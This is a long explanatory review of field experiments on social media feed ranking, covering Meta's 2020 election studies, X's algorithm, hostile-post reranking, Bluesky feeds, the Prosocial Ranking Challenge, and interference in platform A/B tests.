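D = (control group's average use − person's use) / control group's average use

Use is the share of days on which someone viewed at least five items. A score based on use is 1 for a person who stayed away completely and averages 0 in the control group. Suppose the group offered $150 had an average score of 0.8 and differed from the control group by 0.04 standard deviations on some outcome. Dividing 0.04 by 0.8 gives an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations for staying away completely. This estimate applies to people who would leave the platform for $150 but not without the payment.

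Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. Facebook deactivation also seems to have reduced knowledge of general news, and possibly belief in false stories circulating online. The effects on affective and issue polarization, the perceived legitimacy of the election, and turnout were precisely estimated and close to zero.

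An earlier and smaller experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and others found that leaving Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections did reduce polarization. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow suggests that the results differed because people hear so much about politics during a presidential campaign that Facebook may add little. If so, the 2020 results may not apply to politically quieter years.

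### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

An experiment measures the difference between two feeds, so a change to the usual feed can alter the result as much as a change to the experimental one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote, when false claims of election fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper on chronological feeds.

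Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of views of links to news outlets and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

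Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of posts in the usual feed and about 4.4% in the chronological feed, which is 69% more. If the measures lowered the usual feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation puts the usual feed's share without them at 3.4%. The chronological feed would then have contained 28% more untrustworthy content than the usual feed. The correction should be smaller if the measures began at the election, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before it.

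The calculation is only a guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the dates do not match exactly and that a surge in election misinformation may have led them to overestimate the fall.

Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, acknowledging in their paper that the results might have differed if they had compared the usual ranking with another system. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this acknowledgment does not cover a control condition that changed during the experiment. *Science* published their letter with an editorial called "Context matters in social media". The journal's editors wanted to add a more prominent caveat to the original paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science editors raise new doubts on Meta's claims it isn't polarizing*.

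The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also matters for interpreting the results on attitudes. If the usual feed was temporarily better than normal, a chronological feed had less room to improve on it. In the other two feed experiments, the changed feeds still used Facebook's ranking, so the emergency measures probably applied to both groups and may have left less harmful content for the treatments to remove. However, the advertising and deactivation experiments ended at the election, before most of the drop that Bagchi and colleagues observed, and also found no effect on polarization. The emergency measures alone are therefore unlikely to explain all the null results.

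The measures may also have changed ranking in the way their designers intended, at least for the content people saw. Bagchi and colleagues suggest it might be worth keeping such measures between elections. Some Facebook employees have said the company ended the measures because it wanted growth.

### Research by a company's permission

Under the terms the academics negotiated, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block publication. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta did not pay them for the work.

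Meta nevertheless funded recruitment, payments to participants and data collection, and some of its employees were co-authors. According to the working-paper version of the advertising study, Meta also wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, and the outside researchers reviewed and approved that code. Several of the academics disclosed earlier research funding from the company.

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to evaluate the collaboration. Wagner called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but Iyer reports that he also said "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers." Both judgements can be true, because a company that helps choose the research questions can influence what the public learns without altering the results.

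Preregistration does not solve this problem, because it binds only the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed while the study ran. They do not show that Meta did this, and the emergency measures had an obvious purpose other than influencing the study. Meta still has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of those measures.

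Critics also depend on Meta's cooperation. Bagchi and colleagues conducted their study without Meta's involvement, but they obtained their data under an agreement with the company, which has not updated that dataset since 2022. They call for independent audits and for platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms.

### Two readings of the results

One reading is that feeds have little influence on political attitudes. In a news release from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess says that ranking greatly affects people's experience of a platform, but that there is limited evidence that it affects their attitudes or their behaviour elsewhere. Results from five quite different treatments, including removing the platform itself, support this view.

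This reading also has a plausible mechanism. Political posts made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, or roughly 36 of the 267 posts the average control participant saw each day. If like-minded sources supplied the same share of these as of everything else, treated participants lost only about seven political posts a day from their own side. They could still get political content from television, friends and the rest of the internet during a presidential campaign. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views.

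The other reading is that experiments lasting three months during one election could not show how feeds matter. The Integrity Institute compares the experiments' effects, which were less than 0.03 standard deviations, with nationwide growth of 1.1 standard deviations in affective polarization. It concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to that growth, though it sees other reasons to doubt that theory.

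Affective polarization grew by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year. Suppose, implausibly, that Facebook's feed caused all of this growth and that its influence built up evenly over time. A better feed would then prevent about 0.005 standard deviations of growth in three months. The smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could expect to detect was 0.019, nearly four times as large, so their experiment would probably have produced a null result even if the feed were responsible for the whole trend.

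This argument works only if a feed's influence builds up slowly. If people became hostile mainly because of what they had seen in the past few weeks, removing that material should have had a visible effect by December. The experiments are strong evidence against such a large, quick and reversible influence. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effects varied with how long people had used Facebook, but they accept that their design could not capture effects that accumulate over years.

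There are other reasons to be cautious about the first reading. The like-minded experiment only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and increasing that exposure might do more harm than reducing it does good. None of the experiments could show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials rest on assumptions that can easily fail on social media, especially when the outcome concerns a whole society.

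Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments, studies of new users and replications in other countries. Recruiting more people for another three-month study would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would not show whether small effects add up over years.

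## Experiments run independently of the platforms

Researchers can also change people's feeds without a company's permission, which lets them choose their own questions and test rankings that no company offers. However, they lack the company's data and its control over what appears on people's phones.

### Changing a feed from outside

The simplest method is to pay people to use a setting that the platform already provides. X, for example, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). This method can work on phones as well as computers, but it tests only feeds that the platform already offers, and researchers mostly have to trust participants to keep to the setting.

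With a browser extension, like the one that rearranged search results, researchers can test rankings of their own. A typical extension works as follows:

1. A participant opens X in a browser on a computer, and X sends a batch of posts.
2. Before the posts appear on the screen, the extension passes them to the researchers' server.
3. Classifiers on the server score the text of each post, and the server changes the order. Some versions also remove or add posts.
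4. The browser displays the new feed.

The control group's posts make the same trip and come back in their original order, so that both groups wait equally long.

These extensions do not change feeds in phone apps, where most social media use happens. The platform still chooses which posts reach the browser, so researchers who want to add others must find them elsewhere. Text classifiers can't classify a photo or video that has no caption. Few people will install such software. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants.

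Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed for other users, which gives researchers another way to run experiments independently. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) built a feed that collects scientific posts from each user's network, and more than 1,000 people use it every day as they would one of the platform's own feeds. Researchers who build a feed control its ranking completely, but so far they can do this only on a few decentralized platforms.

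### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 using X's own setting for switching feeds. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed and returning for the final survey, which 4,965 people completed. About 85% said they had kept to that feed always or most of the time.

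Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who started with the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off for people who started with the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations and marks with an asterisk those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

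| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All political views combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
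| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on the combined measure (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

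Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. The switching-off experiment had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the switching-on experiment, so a small sample cannot explain the lack of a reversal. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the combined measure, which excludes a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose the algorithm shows a user posts by a political activist, and the user follows the activist. If the user later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows posts from everyone the user follows. Someone who has never used the algorithmic feed may never have come across the activist.

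The researchers could check this for the 2,387 participants who shared which accounts they followed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, and their interest in liberal accounts did not change detectably. After seven weeks with the algorithm, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

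This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because it randomized feeds, not follows. Turning on the algorithm raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, so much of the shift in views probably came from reading the algorithmic feed itself. The asymmetry could also arise because people who had turned off X's default feed differ from those who had kept it, for instance in how much control they want over what they read, and so react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits did not change the results, but it could not adjust for personality. Randomly assigning new users their first feed would separate the two explanations.

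Meta's chronological-feed experiment also switched an algorithm off. If the explanation based on follows is correct, the experiment's null result is weak evidence of how Facebook's algorithm affected people when they first used it.

The algorithmic feed contained a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organizations. Someone who knew this could have predicted which way users' views would move when the algorithm was switched on, but would have been wrong to expect the opposite movement when it was switched off. A forecast therefore has to consider what users have already seen and whom they have followed, as well as how the two feeds differ.

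The researchers preregistered the experiment, but their sample was too small to test reliably whether the effects differed by party. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected. They may also be specific to X in 2023, with its owner and algorithm at the time.

Affective polarization did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties may be too rigid to shift quickly, but a more narrowly targeted change to the same platform shifted them in a week.

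### Moving hostile posts up or down

The Meta experiments changed broad features of the feed, such as its order or the politics of its sources. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead targeted posts they had specific reasons to think would polarize users. *Science* published the study in 2025.

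They took their definition from earlier research on threats to democracy, which lists eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgement of politicized facts

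A large language model checked each political post for these attitudes, and the researchers classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In earlier work, the model had agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. A laboratory test with a fixed feed had shown that ranking such posts lower reduced polarization.

The field experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election. For the first three days, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's politics. The extension deleted nothing from the first group's feeds, so users could still find the hostile posts if they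 scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 took part in the experiment with fewer hostile posts and 529 in the one with more. The table compares each treated group with its controls. The surveys used scales from 0 to 100, including a feeling thermometer for the other party.

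| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

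All these effects on feelings are statistically significant, although two only just. The confidence interval for the first group's warmth after the experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the second group's from −4.79 to −0.17. The result is convincing because two opposite changes produced opposite effects, in surveys both during and after the experiment. Participants are also unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers, since 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

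This study is the best evidence that a change in content can predict a change in attitudes. The researchers preregistered it, named the content in advance, and correctly predicted the direction of the effect both when people saw more of that content and when they saw less. The result therefore counts against the strong form of the claim, that a component's quality gives no information about social effects. However, the classifier's agreement with human raters would not have been enough to make the prediction, because it shows only that the model can recognize hostile posts. The researchers expected less polarization because of the laboratory test, which had measured how people respond to such posts.

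The size of the change in content poorly predicted the size of its effect on feelings. Before the treatment, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. Cutting that by 91% removes nearly ten posts in every hundred, while raising it by 23% adds only two or three. Yet the two changes moved feelings by about the same amount. The confidence intervals are wide enough for the true effects to differ, and the added posts may have been more striking than those the extension demoted.

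Two further findings are exploratory and need confirmation, because the researchers did not plan the tests in advance. Three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings towards the other party: dislike of its supporters, opposition to cooperation, and biased judgement of facts. Political posts also drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds more widely, a feed that optimizes for engagement would spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts in general.

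The study covered partisan Americans who used X in a browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political, a condition that excluded about a quarter of those who applied. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, so it could not show whether warmer feelings last or whether they would keep growing if the ranking stayed in place.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky to test how a ranking affects what people believe about one another. Their study appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* gives its main results. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

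- a feed ranked by predicted engagement, built to resemble those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely

Brady told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern's business school, that the third feed made no top-down decision about content and only evened out users' influence. That description fits the demotion of frequent posters, but demoting toxic posts depends on a judgement about content. The feed did both at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

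The engagement feed increased the political content and moral outrage people saw by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The ranking rule was the same in both periods, so a test in October would have underestimated the feed's effect in November by about half.

People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They became worse at judging what others found acceptable. They underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which was not the kind of error the researchers had expected. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed and made these judgements more accurate.

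People with the engagement feed saw more outrage but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that they might. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, in which engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional political content. This made them intend to post more of it themselves. An intention reported in a laboratory is easier to change than a habit on a real network, where users have their own friends and reasons for posting.

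In the same laboratory studies, a ranking meant to bridge political divides reduced such content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was. A feed can misrepresent public opinion by showing too little hostility as well as too much, so removing as much hostility as possible is the wrong goal for a feed meant to represent opinion accurately.

In Brady's experiment, the change in content predicted a change in people's perceptions of their network, with one unexpected result, but did not predict a change in their behaviour. Believing that one's network is hostile is also different from becoming hostile. Bluesky's users lean left, so results might differ on a platform with a more even political mix.

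### Ranking for approval across divides

Piccardi and colleagues mainly demoted harmful posts. Another approach, bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that people on different sides of a divide both value, which might improve relations between groups. X uses this idea in Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts, where a note needs support from users who usually disagree.

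A simple way to do this is to score each post by its less favourable audience:

bridging score = min(r, d)

In this formula, r and d are the ratings that an average Republican and an average Democrat would give the post on a scale from 1 to 5, and min means the lower of the two. Suppose Republicans would give one post a 5 and Democrats a 2, while both would give another post a 3. The first post has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, but the second ranks higher because its bridging score is 3 and the first post's is only 2. With this score, enthusiasm on one side cannot make up for dislike on the other, as it can in the weighted sum of an engagement formula.

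The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this idea alongside others. Jonathan Stray, who also led the 2022 paper on building human values into recommender systems, and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms. A panel of academics judged the entries. The team then tested three of the entries, plus two rankings of its own, on Facebook, X and Reddit:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as scored by classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
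- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** does the same and also moves down posts with insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar traits.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political and social issues with others that have a bridging score of at least 3, using a language model to guess the two ratings.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed, largely with posts that contradict stereotypes of the parties, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
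- **Add News** inserts articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankings define bridging by how a post is written, while Diverse Approval defines it by who would like the post, so they can fail in different ways. The researchers had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments. They did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, so if Diverse Approval had little effect, either the idea or the predictions could be the reason.

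### What the five rankings changed

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The two Jigsaw rankings started in early September and the others in October, so participants had used them for about three or four months by the final survey in January. That survey drew 3,739 responses, while the team had hoped for up to 12,000. The team detected no difference in dropout between the groups.

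The table gives the effects on four of the ten preregistered outcomes, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The experience scores combine answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful on a platform or seen content that was bad for the world. Lower scores are worse.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Experiences on the platforms | News knowledge | Well-being |
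|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | +0.003 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | +0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.016 |
| **All five pooled** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **−0.024** | **−0.003** |

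The preregistered main test pooled all five rankings, so it tested whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarization at all, not which change is best. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. Stray and colleagues also highlight a 1.5-degree fall in the feeling-thermometer gap between the two sides, which averaged about 40 degrees. Taken alone, that fall narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

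The pooled effect on polarization needs some caution because the team tested ten primary outcomes. Its p-value is about 0.02, and the strictest correction for ten tests would require 0.005. People also reported slightly worse experiences online. This decline passes the stricter test, so it is the clearest effect of these prosocial rankings on the survey answers.

There are also reasons to believe the effect on polarization. All five estimates are in the same direction, and the change in degrees is similar to those found in two earlier experiments, by Piccardi and colleagues and by Levy. In Levy's experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became about 1 degree less polarized. The finding also need not conflict with Meta's null results, because an effect of 0.027 is within the limit of 0.03 that the Integrity Institute gives for Meta's three feed experiments.

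The results for individual rankings are less certain than the pooled result. Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect in reducing polarization, but this does not show that they work better than the other three. The largest and smallest estimates differ by only 0.033, and each has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw rankings, even though only one had a significant effect.

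How much a ranking changed the feed also did little to predict its effect. Both Jigsaw rankings moved posts by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50, but the estimated effect of one was nearly three times that of the other. Diverse Approval, the most direct application of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect of all.

*Add News* was meant to increase knowledge of public affairs, and it did put reliable news into people's feeds. But its estimated effect on news knowledge was negative, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The ranking also had the largest estimated effect on polarization, which was not its main purpose, although Levy's experiment had given the researchers some reason to expect it.

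The knowledge test may partly explain this result. Participants judged whether five recent headlines, taken from the top political stories on Google News, were true or false. People could have learned about such stories almost anywhere during an election campaign. A test on the articles that *Add News* had inserted might have shown some learning.

The average effect on news knowledge, which was close to zero and not significant, may also hide a difference between groups. The five rankings together lowered news knowledge by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, while Democrats showed no significant change. The researchers planned to compare the parties, but they made many such comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the rankings harmed a substantial minority of participants.

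Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and beliefs about the other side's support for violence did not change significantly. The last result is a problem for the theory behind *Challenging Stereotypes*, a ranking meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about political opponents. If anything, people with that ranking came to see their opponents as slightly more supportive of violence. One secondary outcome, general trust in other people, improved by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

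The effects may have been small partly because participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues averaged 44 minutes, having agreed to use X every day and only on the web. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform applied such rankings to everyone and on phones, but their design could not test this.

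### Toxic posts, engagement and well-being

Platforms have a commercial reason to worry about demoting toxic posts. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which found that toxic content causes people to engage more. If so, users should spend less time on a feed that shows less of it.

The newer experiments only partly support this. With *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.22 fewer on Reddit, but 0.48 more on X, so their total time hardly changed. These shifts are noticeable against averages of two to six minutes per platform. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes on X, whether they removed hostile posts from view or added them. On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement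 feed did.

The same component can therefore reduce engagement on one platform and increase it on another. Stray and colleagues take the increase on X as evidence that a platform's existing ranking need not be the best possible for business, so there would be room to improve it for society without hurting the business. However, one prosocial ranking, *Diverse Approval*, reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

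The paper reports headline changes in time spent of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X for all five rankings together. These figures may describe only the two Jigsaw rankings, because they almost exactly match the figures it gives elsewhere for those two alone and fit poorly with the result for *Diverse Approval*.

In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while they were using the feed. But when the researchers asked after the experiment how often social media had made them feel various emotions over the past week, the difference was no longer detectable.

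The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured mental health with a standard World Health Organization questionnaire, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life over the past two weeks. Demoting toxic posts changed the score by 0.003 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.06. For all five rankings pooled, the interval excludes changes larger than about 0.04 in either direction. This null result is much more informative than the one for news knowledge, whose pooled interval is more than twice as wide. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being either, even though X's algorithm had changed what people read and whom they followed.

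One explanation is that the questionnaire's broad questions reflect work, health and family as well, which matter much more than a few minutes in a browser. Stray and colleagues also tried to measure short-term reactions, using questions in people's feeds about whether a platform had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no significant effects, possibly because few people answered. A designer who knows only that a filter removes most insults from a feed could reasonably predict a calmer few minutes of scrolling, but these experiments give no grounds for predicting better mental health.

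## What experiments on individual users leave out

In the feed experiments described so far, a limited number of people used a changed feed while nearly everyone around them kept the usual one. Platforms and regulators usually want to know what would happen if everyone had the new feed. The global treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between giving a change to everyone and giving it to no one. A user-randomized experiment measures this effect only if one person's feed has no effect on other people. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

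A simple formula shows what interference can do to an estimate:

outcome = a + b × (own treatment) + c × (share of users treated)

Suppose a user's average outcome is a, plus b if that user has the new feed rather than the usual one, plus c times the share of all users who have the new feed. If 10% of users have it, their average outcome is a + b + 0.1c, and the control group's is a + 0.1c. The experiment measures the difference, which is b whatever the value of c. If everyone had the new feed, the average would be a + b + c, and if nobody had it, the average would be a. The global treatment effect is the difference between these two averages, b + c.

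Suppose the outcome is affective polarization, measured in standard deviations, and b is −0.03, close to the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The values of c in the table are invented.

| What happens between people | Experiment finds (b) | c | Effect of a full rollout (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer users also calm their friends | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Nothing | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
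| Writers find new ways to provoke | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The same experimental result is compatible with a large improvement, a small one or a slight deterioration. Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval around b but would not help estimate c, because the share of treated users around them is the same for both groups. To estimate c, researchers have to compare places or periods where that share differs.

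### Algorithms that learn from each other's users

In a typical A/B test, both versions of the recommender train on the pooled clicks of both groups. The control version therefore learns from clicks on items that only the treated version would have shown. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

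Brennan and colleagues found signs that shared data carried the effects of a new version into the control group in a test on a large industrial recommender system. The new version boosted recently published content in a quarter of the test, with whole countries assigned to one version or the other. Users in control countries also watched more recent content if their viewing habits resembled those of treated countries. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern, so the influence ran mainly one way. Suppose the boost raises recent content from 20% to 30% of views in treated countries, and shared data raise it to 22% in control countries. The measured gain would then be 8 percentage points instead of 10. However, this evidence is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not firmly establish the cause.

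Shared data can also make the worse algorithm win. Suppose a platform chooses between two videos for each of many groups of viewers. The better video gets 0.6 clicks per showing and the other gets 0.5. A "greedy" algorithm always shows whichever video has done better so far. When it runs alone, an unlucky start makes it settle on the worse video in 30% of the groups, so it loses an average of 0.03 clicks per showing. A second algorithm picks at random 10% of the time. It finds the better video for every group but still shows the worse one 5% of the time, so it loses only 0.005.

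When the two share data in an A/B test, the greedy algorithm learns from the other's random choices and loses almost nothing. It wins the test by about 0.005 clicks per showing, although it would do worse by 0.025 if each algorithm ran alone. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that such reversals occur for a standard class of learning algorithms when the worse one explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the better algorithm still wins the test.

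They also suggest that a test has probably favored the wrong algorithm if overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users. Platforms often release a new algorithm to a growing share of users, so they can watch for this.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

These examples concern clicks, but a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms had the social aim of getting people to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for each user in a random 10% sample until one had appeared in that user's feed.

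The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. The ranking change worked as intended, since 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. But the campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use, increased it. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

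Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, and that when these users watched the reminders, it learned from their response and began to recommend more entertainment. Recommendations did shift towards categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games and anime. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, hardly changed.

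The randomized comparison is stronger evidence for the increase than for this explanation. The estimates imply that night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, which is a lot to attribute to one clip of about thirty seconds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, while the share for games rose by 3.9%.

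The control group's recommendations came partly from the same models, so some of the effect may have reached the control group too. This leakage would shrink the difference between the groups, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They suggest that leakage was probably small, because the campaign changed at most about one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations and the system bases each user's profile mainly on that user's own viewing. But they did not measure the leakage, and a rollout to everyone would produce about ten times as much of the new data.

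### Creators competing for the same views

Some changes apply to creators, so platforms test them by randomizing creators instead of users. Interference is almost unavoidable in these experiments, because a view that goes to one video cannot go to another.

Suppose ten creators share 100 views, and a platform boosts five of them. The boosted creators average 11.2 views and the others average 8.8, so the boost appears to add 2.4 views per creator. But if the platform boosts all ten, they still share 100 views and average 10, the same as with no boost. In the formula, b is 2.4 and c is −2.4, so the global treatment effect is zero.

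The 56% comes from a real test of a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, the short-video service of the Chinese app WeChat, reported in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024). Half the videos were in the treatment group, and they received 56% of the showings. The researchers also ran a much more expensive test that kept the two groups of creators from competing. On one outcome, the ordinary comparison found a significant benefit where the second test found significant harm, so the platform would have released a worse algorithm if it had relied on the ordinary comparison.

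Platforms have adopted improved rankings that place each treated item roughly where it would be if every item had the treatment. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, found that these rankings can also give misleading results. An advertising system spreads each advertiser's budget over the day, so an advert shown often in the morning will appear less in the afternoon. This links the results of earlier and later sessions, and the improved ranking does not correct for that link.

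### Friends

People also respond to what their friends do. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment in which encouragement from peers raised posting by about 0.7%. This effect is small, but each additional post can prompt responses from other people.

Whether friends use a platform at all matters much more. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average user wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else kept using the platforms. When the researchers told students to assume that all other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37, about 29% and 21% less.

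This is direct evidence that a platform's value to one person depends on other people's choices. It concerns whether friends are on the platform, so it does not show that changing how a friend's feed is ranked would change anyone's political feelings.

### Does ranking change what people produce?

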